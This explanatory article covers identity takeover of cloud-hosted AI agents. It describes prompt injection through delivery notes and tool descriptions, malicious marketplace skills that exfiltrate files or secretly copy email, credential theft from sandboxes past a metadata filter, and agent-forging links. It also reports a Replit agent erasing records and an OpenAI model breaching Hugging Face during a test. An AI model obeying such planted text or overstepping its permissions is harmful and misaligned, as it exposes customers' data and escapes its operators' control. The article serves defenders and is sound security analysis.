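# Identity takeover of cloud-hosted AI agents through malicious skills and prompt injection

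## How a cloud-hosted agent gets its identity, tools and instructions

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so the text it produces can query a database, send a message or change a file. Many companies run their agents on cloud platforms, where each agent has an identity with a list of permissions. The cloud checks that identity whenever the agent tries to read or change something. An attacker who gets instructions to the model, through an add-on that somebody installed or through text the agent reads while working, may be able to use that identity in ways its owner never approved. This is called identity takeover. It depends on fairly ordinary cloud machinery, which is easiest to explain by following one agent.

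An invented online retailer has a customer-support agent on its public website, where anyone can chat with it. The agent looks up orders in the retailer's database, follows a returns procedure that the operations team installed, and keeps a memory of past conversations so that returning customers don't have to start over. It runs on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the agent-hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), in the same cloud account as eleven internal agents that staff use for work such as finance, hiring and stock control. Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack*, an analysis by a company that sells agent security, uses a similar layout in its attack scenario, where a public agent that records sales enquiries shares a tool gateway with the chief financial officer's private assistant.

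### One request, step by step

When a customer asks a website why a parcel is late, the website's server passes the question to AWS's AgentCore, which opens a session in a microVM, a small virtual machine that no other session shares. The microVM runs the harness, the ordinary software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and applies any approval rules. Developers used to write the harness themselves or take it from a framework. AWS announced a managed version in April 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds new features to help developers build agents faster* (2026) and has since made it generally available. Developers who use it specify a model, instructions and tools, and AWS supplies the harness.

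The harness first builds the model's input from the operator's standing instructions, short descriptions of the installed skills, the list of available tools, any relevant records from memory, and the customer's message. The model receives all of this as one run of text. Markers separate the parts, and developers train models to give the operator's part more weight, but nothing in the mechanism forces a model to follow one part and treat another only as information.

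The model then produces either a reply or a tool call, which is structured text naming a tool and its arguments, in this case the order lookup and an order number. The call has no effect outside the model until the harness reads it and runs the tool, whose code contacts the orders database. The cloud checks whether the agent's identity permits the read and returns either the record or an error. The harness adds that result to the input and calls the model again. A second round might query the carrier's tracking system. When the model writes a reply with no tool call, the harness sends it to the customer, and the agent may store something about the exchange for next time. According to AWS's *AgentCore harness*, memories and files can persist after the microVM has expired and a new one has replaced it.

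AWS's *Security and access controls* explains that the managed harness rejects any request whose final message contains a ready-made tool call, so outsiders can get tools to run only through the model's reasoning. Customers who host their own agent code on AgentCore without the managed harness have to build this check themselves. The harness validates the structure of a request but does not inspect the meaning of prompts, and AWS makes customers responsible for preventing prompt injection. Any text that leads the model to propose a tool call will therefore get that call run unless another rule stops it, so a stranger in the chat window can reach the orders database through the model.

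### The execution role

Whether the order lookup succeeds depends on whether the agent's identity is allowed to perform that action on that resource, and the model has no part in that decision. On AWS, the identity is an execution role, which has no password. Its permissions policy lists actions and the resources on which the role may perform them. Its trust policy names who may assume the role. The version in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* names the AgentCore service, acting for resources in the customer's own account.

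For the support agent, a sensible permissions policy would allow reading from the orders table, reading and writing one memory store, calling a model and writing logs. The cloud refuses any action that no policy allows. Whoever writes the policy can limit an entry to two actions on one named storage bucket, or use a wildcard to cover many actions or resources. AWS's sample role for the harness permits calls to every foundation model in every region, and AWS advises customers to narrow such entries for production.

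The permission check compares the role, the action and the resource, sometimes with conditions, but it has no access to the conversation that led to the call. An agent looking up a stranger's parcel makes the same call as when it looks up the user's own, with a different parcel number.

The retailer's setup makes this worse. Its web server authenticates to AgentCore with ordinary AWS credentials, and AWS notes that the harness does not pass the individual user's identity to the tools for such callers. Every lookup runs under the same role, so that role must be able to read every customer's orders. Only the tool's code, or a sentence in the agent's instructions, restricts a conversation to the right customer's orders. An operator can avoid this by requiring each user to present a token from a login service, so the tools can use credentials scoped to that user.

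Microsoft makes the same distinction for its own platform. In "attended" use, the agent works with the user's delegated permissions, while in "unattended" use, the agent's own role assignments and other authorization policies determine what it can access. A support agent that serves anonymous visitors effectively has to run unattended.

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) models an agent as a tuple *A* = (*M*, *T*, *E*, *P*), where *M* is the language model, *T* the set of tools, *E* the environment in which they run and *P* the agent's authority. Risk arises when *P* exceeds the minimum the task requires and spreads through calls to the tools in *T*, especially when untrusted input influences those calls. In practice, much of *P* comes from *E*, because a tool started inside a cloud machine inherits that machine's credentials and network access, even if nobody had that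 tool in mind when granting them.

### Temporary credentials and the metadata service

The tool's code still has to prove to the database that it holds the role. The old way was to store a long-lived key in a configuration file. Such a key works until somebody revokes it. Copies tend to end up in source repositories, container images, logs and laptops, and anyone replacing the key has to find them all.

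Cloud platforms now mostly issue temporary credentials, short-lived keys that prove to the cloud that a caller holds a role. A workload fetches its own from a metadata service, an internal address that programs inside the machine can reach. On AgentCore the sequence runs roughly like this:

1. AgentCore takes on the execution role and makes temporary credentials available at the metadata address of the session's microVM.
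2. The tool's code, usually through a standard AWS library, requests them from that address.
3. The library signs the database request with them.
4. The cloud verifies the signature, works out which role it belongs to, and checks that role's permissions.
5. The credentials expire, and the library fetches new ones when it needs them.

The developer never handles a secret, and a leaked key soon stops working. Microsoft gives much the same reasons for its own scheme, which lets an agent authenticate without secrets in prompts, code or connection strings, but the scheme works differently. When an agent on Microsoft's platform invokes a tool that uses the agent's identity, the hosting service obtains a token through an exchange with Microsoft's identity system. The token is for only one downstream service, such as file storage, and that service checks the agent's role assignments before granting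 access.

A drawback of the AWS design is that any code or actor inside the virtual machine can obtain the role's credentials from the metadata endpoint, as AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* states. This includes the retailer's order-lookup tool and any script that arrived with an add-on. It also includes commands the model writes, since the managed harness gives each agent a command shell.

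AWS therefore advises customers to give the execution role no more privileges than the users who can invoke the agent. This is good advice for an internal tool, but it is hard to follow for the support agent if the people in the chat window count as its users. An anonymous visitor has no right to read the orders table, but the agent needs to read it to do its job.

### Default identities on the main platforms

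Many operators use the role that the platform provides instead of writing their own. AgentCore's console can create an execution role automatically. Its command-line tool creates one when a customer deploys a harness project without naming a role, and gives it permissions for the features the customer has configured. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* reports that an earlier default role let an attacker reach other agents in the same account and region, and that AWS dealt with the excess permissions only in September 2026.

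Google renamed Vertex AI, which included its agent products, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform at its Cloud Next conference, as The Next Web's *Google just launched its agentic enterprise play* (2026) reported. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) still used that name in late November. The platform hosts agents on Agent Runtime. By default, these agents share a Google-managed service account that still has an older product name, the AI Platform Reasoning Engine Service Agent, according to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*. Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* states that an agent can reach everything its service account can reach, so a permission that an administrator adds to the shared account for one agent goes to every agent that uses it. Google recommends a separate identity for each agent, but the developer has to select it at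 deployment.

Microsoft's equivalent is the Agent Service in Microsoft Foundry. All unpublished agents in a Foundry project share one identity. When an agent is published, it gets its own identity, but the old permissions do not carry over, so an administrator has to grant them again. Microsoft tells customers to treat the shared identity as having a broader "blast radius".

The retailer's twelve agents would share one identity on Google's default settings, and on Microsoft's while they were unpublished in the same project. On AWS, the number of identities would depend on which roles the retailer attached. All three companies have recently been moving towards giving each agent its own identity. The most recent move was AWS's IAM for Agents, which ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) covered at its launch.

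### Skills and tool servers

The returns procedure in the example is a skill, an installable bundle of plain-language instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a kind of task. According to AWS's *Skills*, AgentCore follows an open standard in which every skill has a SKILL.md file containing a name and description, followed by the instructions. A skill can also include folders for scripts, reference documents and other assets.

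A skill reaches the model in two stages. At the start, the harness puts only the skill's name and description into the standing instructions, which takes about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). When a customer wants to send back a pair of shoes, the model matches the request to the description and issues a tool call that loads the full text. This keeps the input short, but a sentence or two of description, written by the skill's author, largely determines when the model loads the rest.

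AgentCore can load skills from AWS's own catalogue, a storage bucket that the customer owns (using the execution role to fetch them), the machine's file system, or any public or private Git repository. It fetches them once in each session. AWS states that the harness treats content from all these sources as trusted input and validates neither the content nor its source, so the customer is responsible for checking both.

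Agents also gain abilities through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. An MCP server offers a list of functions, each with a name, a description and defined parameters. The model proposes a call, and the server's code executes it and returns a result. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* summarises a white paper by Noma Security, another vendor in this market, that contrasts MCP servers with skills. Defenders can log what an MCP server receives and returns. They can also see that a skill has loaded, but its instructions then work inside the model's reasoning, so defenders can only guess whether a particular line of the skill caused a later deletion or email.

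The model also reads the descriptions of MCP tools as text, and in the Zenity Labs scenario one of these descriptions contains the attack. Agents on a shared AgentCore gateway discover tools at runtime, so they can all use a newly registered server without any change to their code.

Noma also argues that skills are harder than MCP servers to swap for a malicious version after installation, because skills are usually static files updated by hand, whereas a carelessly configured MCP server fetches its latest release at every start. Skills from Git seem to lose that advantage on AgentCore, because the harness clones the repository again for each session. The settings AWS lists for a Git source cover the address, subdirectory and login details, but not which version to use.

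### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. An attacker can inject the text directly by typing it to the agent, as any visitor to the retailer's website could, or indirectly by placing it in content the agent reads while working, such as a delivery note attached to an order. The support agent might not read that note until weeks later, when somebody asks about the parcel.

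## What identity takeover means and how it differs from similar attacks

Suppose the person who wrote the delivery note also placed the order, and now asks the support agent about the parcel. The agent looks up the order, reads the note, follows an instruction in it and includes other customers' addresses in its reply. The attacker has read part of the orders table without logging in to anything. The cloud recorded only a read that the agent's role was permitted to make.

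Identity takeover occurs when an attacker gains the use of an agent's execution role, meaning that the cloud carries out actions for the attacker that it would have refused if the attacker had asked directly. An attacker here is anyone who deliberately obtains something the owner has not authorised them to have. The definition covers any method of entry, including prompt injection and malicious skills. Either of these can succeed without leading to a takeover, for instance if the attacker only gets the agent to write a rude reply.

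### Steering and credential theft

In steering, the agent makes the attacker's calls from inside its platform, whereas in credential theft the attacker makes the calls using the role's credentials, which have been taken off the platform. Sasi Levi, who leads security research at Noma Security, was describing steering when he told the Israeli technology news site CTech that "the attacker does not necessarily need your credentials" and may only need influence over something the agent will read.

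| | Steering | Credential theft |
|---|---|---|
| Where the calls come from | The agent's own virtual machine and tools | Any computer the attacker chooses |
| How long access lasts | As long as the attacker's text keeps reaching the model: one session, or many if the text sits in memory or in a skill | Until the credentials expire, or longer if the attacker can go back for new ones |
| What limits the attacker | The role's permissions, the agent's tools and network, the harness's approval rules, and whether the model goes along | The role's permissions, plus any condition the customer has set on where calls may come from |
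| What traces remain | Cloud log entries under the agent's role, and the conversation if the operator keeps it | Cloud log entries under the agent's role, possibly from an unfamiliar address, with no conversation to explain them |

Stealing an agent's credentials can give an attacker more than steering the agent would. Sonrai Security, a cloud-security company, showed this in *Sandboxed to Compromised* using AgentCore's Code Interpreter, a service where agents run code and to which customers can attach an execution role. In the interpreter's sandbox mode, which has no external network access, code could reach AWS's storage service but not the service that issues credentials and lets callers check which identity they hold. Code could still reach the metadata service, and Sonrai's researcher copied the role's credentials out of the sandbox. The call that had failed inside the sandbox then worked,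 because the role already had permissions that the sandbox had made unusable.

AWS had a filter that rejected code containing the metadata address, but the researcher bypassed it with little effort. When Sonrai Security reported this, AWS replied that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for the permissions they gave the role. AWS then published its page on credentials management.

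Temporary credentials limit how long a thief can use them. The breach of Salesloft's Drift, which Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, describes as an AI chat agent, involved longer-lived ones. Intruders got into Drift's AWS environment and took OAuth tokens, which give one online service access to a customer's data in another. Many of the tokens were months old and still worked, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the theft exposed more than 700 organisations. The case is mainly relevant to how long stolen access can last, because the tokens were not credentials for an agent's execution role and the intruders used them without steering a model.

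Actions taken with stolen keys appear in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, under the interpreter's identity. Sonrai Security points out that they may blend in with the interpreter's normal reads and writes.

An attacker who steers an agent can also steal its credentials if the agent has a command shell, because the agent can then read them and send them out. Lisichkin (2026), writing for the security company Pillar Security, describes a chain that began with a public GitHub issue, led to command execution in an automated workflow around Google's Gemini CLI coding agent, and could end with access to a Google Cloud project. Once attackers can run commands where the credentials are accessible, whether they steer the agent or steal its credentials depends mostly on what the network allows and how long they want to keep access.

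### The confused deputy

The mistake behind these attacks is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics about which language features people used to a file in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare's engineers gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory.

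The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write there, found the licence, and let it overwrite the file, so Tymshare lost its billing information.

Hardy then considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write user output to SYSX, but the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to it. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct until the engineers added the licence.

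His diagnosis is that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and could not indicate which one a given write should use. Security researchers call a permission like the licence ambient authority, meaning that it applies to every action a program takes, whatever request prompted it. This is convenient because nobody has to attach a permission to each operation. An execution role is also ambient authority, because the cloud's permission check does not depend on the conversation that led to the action.

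Most of the story applies to the retailer's support agent. The agent corresponds to the compiler, its execution role to the licence, and the cloud's permission check to the operating system. The agent's memory store is something like the statistics file, which the program has to write to for its operator's purposes. Other customers' orders correspond to the billing file. A visitor who types in a stranger's order number does what the Tymshare user did with a file name. Each gives a program the name of something that the program can open but they cannot. The customer's right to see their own order corresponds to the Tymshare user's own file permissions. The retailer is worse off here, because Tymshare's operating system could at least identify who had started the compiler, whereas the cloud has no information about which customer is in the chat window.

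The agent case differs from Hardy's because the agent's deputy interprets language. The compiler could treat the user's input only as a file name, whereas a model can take an instruction from any sentence in its input, including a field in a database record that nobody meant as an instruction. Hardy's programmers also knew whose authority each line of code that wrote to a file should use, but they couldn't express it. An agent has no such line of code. A lookup made for the customer and a lookup made because of a delivery note are the same tool call, and telling them apart would require a reliable account of why the model proposed it.

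This affects Hardy's own remedy, the capability, which is a reference that both identifies a file and authorises access to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass. The support agent's nearest equivalent is the per-user login token mentioned earlier, which would stop the visitor who has a stranger's order number.

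Capabilities would protect less against indirect injection. If a finance director's assistant holds the director's token and reads a malicious email, it can carry out the attacker's instruction with the authority of someone entitled to the files. The assistant also has to use the right capability for each step, and if the model chooses among several, an attacker who can influence the model can influence the choice.

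A smaller difference is that the compiler would have overwritten the billing file for anyone who named it, whereas a model may follow an instruction once and refuse it the next time. An attacker may therefore need several attempts, and a refusal during testing gives the owner limited reassurance.

### Jailbreaks and ordinary requests

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. If a visitor jailbreaks the support agent into writing an offensive poem about the retailer, that is not identity takeover. The harness uses the execution role to call the model, but it does that for everyone in the chat window, so the visitor has gained no further access. If the same jailbreak leads the model to propose looking up somebody else's order, and the harness runs the lookup, the visitor has gained the use of the role and the case is steering.

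In the opposite case, an attacker gets the data without fooling the model. Noma Security calls this workflow identity hijacking and published an account of it on September 9, 2026. An AI workflow is an automation in which a model handles some of the steps between a trigger, such as an incoming email, and an action. In an example from IT Brew's *What is workflow identity hijacking?*, an outsider writes to a company's public support address and asks for sensitive information from the finance director's latest email. The workflow finds the information and sends it back. The request contains no hidden instructions. It succeeds because the workflow has privileges that the outsider lacks and doesn't check who sent the request.

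Levi distinguishes this hijacking from prompt injection. Prompt injection manipulates how a model follows instructions, while hijacking exploits "whose authority the workflow uses when executing a valid request". The distinction correctly describes how the attacker gets in, but the case is still identity takeover, because an attacker can steer an agent with an honest-looking request as well as with a deceptive one. If the workflow is an agent with its own execution role, and an outsider gets it to fetch something the outsider has no right to see, the outsider has gained the use of that role. This is closer to Hardy's story than prompt injection is, because the Tymshare user didn't trick the compiler into misreading anything either.

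Bradley Smith, an executive at BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling privileged access, makes the same connection in Alger (2026), *Backdoor Discovered in AI Workflows, Security Leaders Discuss*. He calls it the 1988 confused deputy problem with a deputy that "is no longer human", although Hardy's original deputy was a compiler. More usefully, he points out that nothing in the logs looks wrong, because every line shows an authorised workflow completing an approved task. He also believes that most enterprises already run workflows with this flaw, but he gives no figures. Noma found one instance in Google Workflows and, according to a Noma statement reported by IT Brew, Google has confirmed a fix.

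Two variants fall outside the definition. In the first, a workflow follows fixed steps and uses a model only to extract details such as a name or a date. The model chooses no actions, so the workflow isn't an agent, although it is still a confused deputy. In the second, a workflow runs with a person's privileges. In the product that Elastic's *Workflow authorization* documents, a scheduled workflow without a service account (an identity for software) runs with the privileges of the user who last saved it. An outsider who exploited such a workflow would be using that employee's authority, and could gain more access if a senior employee later saved the workflow, even just to fix a typo.

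Intent also matters. If a customer mistypes an order number and receives a stranger's address, the same flaw has caused a data leak at the retailer, but nobody has taken over an identity.

### AgentForger: a new agent under an employee's account

In AgentForger, the attacker created the agent. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) announced AgentForger on July 23. It affected Workspace Agents, an OpenAI product that lets ChatGPT users at a company build agents that work in their email, chat and file services. A conversational builder sets up each agent from the user's description. Zenity Labs found that a link could contain this description, and that the builder would start acting on it as soon as a logged-in employee opened the link.

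In the demonstration, the attack needed only one click. The builder created an agent, attached services the employee had already connected to ChatGPT, and turned off the Outlook approval step that normally makes the agent ask before sending mail. It then published the agent and scheduled it to run every five minutes. On each run, the agent checked the employee's inbox for emails from the attacker, carried out the tasks in them, and emailed back the results.

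The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes how Zenity Labs used this channel. The agent mapped the organisation's staff and projects, found a database password in Slack, and sent Teams messages in the employee's name asking colleagues to confirm their details on a login page the attacker controlled. OpenAI fixed the flaw four days after the report by removing the part of the link that carried the description. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* says nobody has detected any abuse.

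In AgentForger, the link steered the builder, and the emails then steered the new agent. The attack still falls just outside identity takeover because the identity was the employee's. The forged agent worked through connections that a person had authorised, and it had no execution role for the attacker to gain. This distinction matters to defenders because tightening the permissions policy of a cloud role would not have affected the forged agent. They would have had to find it, delete it and review the employee's connections.

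Zenity Labs classes the flaw as cross-site request forgery, a familiar web attack in which a link or page from elsewhere causes a logged-in user's browser to make a request the user never intended. This is itself a confused-deputy attack, with the browser as the deputy. The new element was how much a single request could do, including removing the approval step that should have caught it.

### Cloud users who bypass the model

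Some attackers already have an account in the victim's cloud, perhaps as a junior employee or through a junior employee's stolen keys. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* shows how such a user can obtain an agent's role with only the permission to run a command in an existing agent's virtual machine. The command runs with full administrative rights next to the agent's own process and can fetch the role's credentials from the metadata service. The agent's instructions and guardrails can't prevent this because the command never passes through the model.

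The user needs to know the target agent's identifier. The method also works only on agents that accept ordinary AWS credentials from their callers, as the retailer's support agent does. Agents that require a token from a login service reject the command. However, BeyondTrust notes that AWS's ready-made full-access policy for AgentCore includes the permission, so staff may well have it even if nobody specifically decided to give it to them.

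This is identity takeover by credential theft, because the attacker gains the use of an agent's execution role, which is all the definition requires. It is also privilege escalation, in which a user with few permissions gains the use of more. The attacker did not have to manipulate a model, so the case is not evidence about prompt injection or how easily models follow strangers' instructions. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* compares it with attacks on older cloud services, where attackers have long used the roles of virtual machines and small hosted functions in the same way. Agent platforms add more places where a command line gives access to a powerful role.

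That same post describes a case that doesn't fit either form well. A customer can give a custom code interpreter its own role, and any cloud user with permission to invoke the interpreter can submit code that acts under that role. Sonrai Security describes this as effectively a role assumption that AWS does not log by default. The calls come from inside the platform, as in steering, but no agent makes them, and the role belongs to a tool rather than to the agent. It seems reasonable to count this as takeover when an agent does its work through that interpreter, though a narrower definition could exclude it. XM Cyber, another security company, has reported privilege escalation by low-privileged users on Google's Vertex AI.

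BeyondTrust also covers users who are allowed to create new agents and attach existing roles to them. This requires more permissions than running a command in an existing agent, but it lets them choose the most powerful role that AgentCore can assume. If no agent held that role before, the attack is ordinary privilege escalation through the agent service, because there was no agent identity to take over.

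### Agents that exceed their scope

An agent can do serious damage under its own role with no attacker involved. *Identity and Authorization* (Kolhe, 2026) mentions a coding agent from Replit, a software-development platform, that erased 1,206 customer records in seconds. If no outsider directed the agent, this was a failure by the agent and whoever gave it permission to delete the records, not identity takeover.

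The break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is less simple. The Decoder reports that an AI system entered the company's production infrastructure through a manipulated dataset and performed more than 17,000 actions, and that OpenAI then accepted responsibility because the system was its own model, running in a performance test. In Gibson (2026), *What the OpenAI incident teaches us about workload identity*, Nicolas Blank of the consultancy NBConsult treats the incident as an example of what can happen when an autonomous system has a goal, tools and enough authority to pursue it across technical boundaries.

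According to that account, nobody had taken the agent's identity from OpenAI, so OpenAI did not suffer an identity takeover. A model did attack Hugging Face. If the model had gained use of a role belonging to one of Hugging Face's own agents, that would count as identity takeover, because the definition doesn't require the attacker to be a person.

Cloud logs alone may not show an investigator whether an attacker steered the agent or the model made a bad decision. If the agent deletes a thousand records, the log shows the same role making the same calls in both cases. The investigator also has to find out what the model had read before it made the calls.

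## Malicious skills: instructions installed with the agent

Some of what a model reads, such as the retailer's returns skill, is installed before any customer writes to the agent. If the operations team had taken that skill from a public marketplace, a stranger would have written part of the agent's instructions. If that stranger were an attacker, they wouldn't need to send the agent a message, because the team would already have installed their instructions.

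### From publication to use

Most of the public evidence concerns OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps, and ClawHub, its official skill marketplace. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that in early 2026, anyone with a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub. No marketplace tied a publication to a verified identity, so only the author vouched for a skill when it was published, and an attacker whose skill was taken down lost only the time spent writing it.

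Two other large sites, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, mainly build their catalogues by crawling public GitHub repositories. A skill can appear there even if nobody at the site has looked at it.

Once a skill has a listing, it competes for a place in the search results. Users may take a high place as a recommendation, but the ranking measures relevance and popularity. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, tested how easily an author can influence it, using a formula modelled on ClawHub's:

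score = word match + similarity of meaning + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

Researchers added a short passage to the SKILL.md files of real ClawHub skills and changed nothing else. With an average number of downloads (579), the altered skills scored above the baseline in 74% of cases. With no downloads, they scored above it in 94% of cases at launch and 40% an hour later. The researchers calculated these results with a copy of the scoring formula, not by attacking the live site. The formula's download term is logarithmic, so the first few hundred downloads raise the score much more than later ones. Attackers can fake downloads, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes inflated download counts and ratings in a real campaign on ClawHub.

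The agent often chooses which skill to install. OpenClaw users can ask for a skill in plain words, and the agent turns the request into a call to ClawHub's installation service. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) explains that if the agent is unsure which skill the user means, it searches ClawHub and takes the top result. A skill that ranks first can therefore be installed without anyone comparing it with the others.

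Even when an agent does compare skills, it relies heavily on the descriptions their authors wrote. Saha and colleagues offered agents pairs of skills that differed only in the wording of their descriptions. Across four models, the agents picked the reworded version 77.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if wording had no effect.

Whoever approves the installation vouches for the skill, usually without reading it. If the skill is malicious, the attacker gets whatever access the agent has. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this ambient authority in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, the same term that applies to Hardy's compiler. On a personal machine, an installed skill can use everything the host program can use, including the files where developers keep their cloud keys. Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, goes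 further, saying that installation gives a skill complete control over the agent's identity. That is roughly right for a script on a machine with no sandbox, but a skill made only of instructions still depends on the model following them.

The skill loads later, when the model matches a request to the skill's description. Nobody checks the text again at this point unless the operator has arranged it. A broad description makes loading more likely, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that malicious ClawHub skills had descriptions broad enough to match many kinds of task. The timing also helps the attacker, because the user has just asked for something related and an extra step in the procedure looks like part of the job.

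### Scripts and instructions

When the agent uses the skill, the harm can come from a bundled script or from the instructions. A script acts with the permissions of the machine it runs on, whether or not the model understands it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, found a calculator skill whose script gave an outsider remote control of the user's machine. An agent could run that script while only trying to add two numbers.

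When the attack is in a skill's instructions, the agent does the harm with its own tools. An email skill in the same study had the agent send hidden copies of messages to an outside address without asking or telling the user. The agent was already allowed to send email, so the skill needed no malicious program. The model might have refused to follow the instructions. The calculator's users had that protection only if the model read the script before running it.

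For a cloud agent, this roughly matches the division between stealing credentials, which a script can do directly, and steering the agent, which works through instructions. The division isn't strict, because a script can also make calls from inside the platform.

Many real skills combine text and code. Liu and colleagues describe a near-exact copy of a legitimate presentation skill, 487 lines long. In three added lines, the attacker instructed the agent to run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files to an outside server. A reviewer who knew the original could easily have missed the change.

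### What researchers found in the registries

Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com in January 2026. They searched the scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, using a language model to help with the instructions, and found 4,287 candidates. They then ran every candidate in an isolated container with fake keys and monitored its files, processes and network traffic. They observed suspicious behavior in 762 cases. Two researchers independently reviewed each case, and the team confirmed a skill as malicious only when both judged it at least probably malicious. They confirmed 157 skills, or 0.16% of the collection. The registries removed all 157 after the team reported them.

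The 157 skills contained 632 instances of 13 attack techniques. The study calls these vulnerabilities, although the skills' developers put them there on purpose. The most common technique was downloading and running outside code (25.2% of instances), followed by manipulating the agent's decisions (18.8%) and collecting credentials (17.7%). In 115 of the skills (73.2%), the researchers found functions that nobody could have inferred from the public description. Nearly half of these hidden functions were connections to undocumented network addresses.

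The SKILL.md file contained 84.2% of the instances, and executable code 8.5%. An instruction to download a program counts as part of SKILL.md even if the program does the damage, so the 84.2% figure doesn't show how many attacks worked purely by persuading a model. The study classed 110 of the 157 skills as mainly running outside code to steal data and 16 as mainly overriding the agent's instructions, while eight did both. One publisher was responsible for 85 of the skills, all built from one template and posing as different brands, so the percentages partly reflect one attacker's habits.

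The count of 157 malicious skills is a minimum. Liu and colleagues rechecked 413 of the candidates they hadn't confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks that became visible only over several sessions. If that share held for all the unconfirmed candidates, it would add about 80 malicious skills. Another 93.2% contained dormant triggers that hadn't fired during the 60-second test. The study doesn't establish how many of these were malicious, so the true total could be much higher.

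Chen and colleagues studied how skills expose credentials. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP in February 2026, filtered them by keyword and code analysis, and ran the remaining candidates with mock credentials. Three reviewers classified the results. They found 520 skills that exposed credentials, of which 83 were malicious and 437 were carelessly written.

Chen and colleagues found a malicious share of 0.49%, about three times what Liu and colleagues found, even though Chen's team counted only skills that affected credentials. A likely reason is that Chen's team kept 18.5% of their sample for closer testing, compared with 4.4% in the other study. They also interacted with the skills by hand over several turns, which would trigger some attacks that a short automatic run misses.

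The careless skills mostly leaked credentials through debug messages, which accounted for 73.5% of the issues in that group. A programmer who prints a key to check that it loaded correctly normally shows it only to whoever is at the screen. But agent frameworks capture printed output and give it to the model, so anyone who can question the agent afterwards may be able to extract the key. If a skill on the retailer's support agent printed the role's temporary credentials for debugging, a visitor in the chat window might obtain them.

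### Poisoned skills in coding agents

The registry studies document the malicious skills that attackers published but don't measure how often agents would follow them. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, using 1,070 malicious skills they generated from 81 handmade ones. These skills contained harmful code in examples and templates meant for reuse, rather than direct orders to do harm. The researchers then gave the agent an ordinary request to process a file. They assumed the skill was already loaded, so their results don't account for attacks that would fail before that point.

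The paper tested eight combinations of four coding agents and five models. A bypass means the agent at least wrote the harmful code. The column for code that ran is more relevant to takeover, because code has no effect until something executes it.

| Harness and model | Bypass | Harmful code ran | Technical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 16.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
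| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 33.5% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 27.0% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

The harness strongly affected how often harmful code ran. With GLM-4.7, it ran about eleven times as often under OpenHands, which relied on the model's own caution, as under Claude Code, which has several layers of checks. Direct orders to do harm failed every time with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.6, the only combination for which Qu and colleagues report that comparison.

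The percentages include runs that crashed or timed out, so some are too low. Under OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.5, only 380 of the 1,070 runs finished, and harmful code ran in 273 of those, or 72%. The corresponding figure for Codex is about 10%. Newer models may do better or worse than those in the table, and none of the four harnesses was a cloud hosting platform like AgentCore.

### ClawHavoc

The largest known campaign, ClawHavoc, was much cruder than these experiments. At the start of February 2026, the security company Koi published *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov, who carried out the audit with his own OpenClaw agent, identified 341 malicious skills, 335 of which seemed to come from ClawHavoc.

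The skills looked professional and offered things people wanted, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summaries and Google Workspace tools. Some had names that were common misspellings of ClawHub. Each had a prerequisites section with instructions to install another program first, and that program was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys people use to log in to servers.

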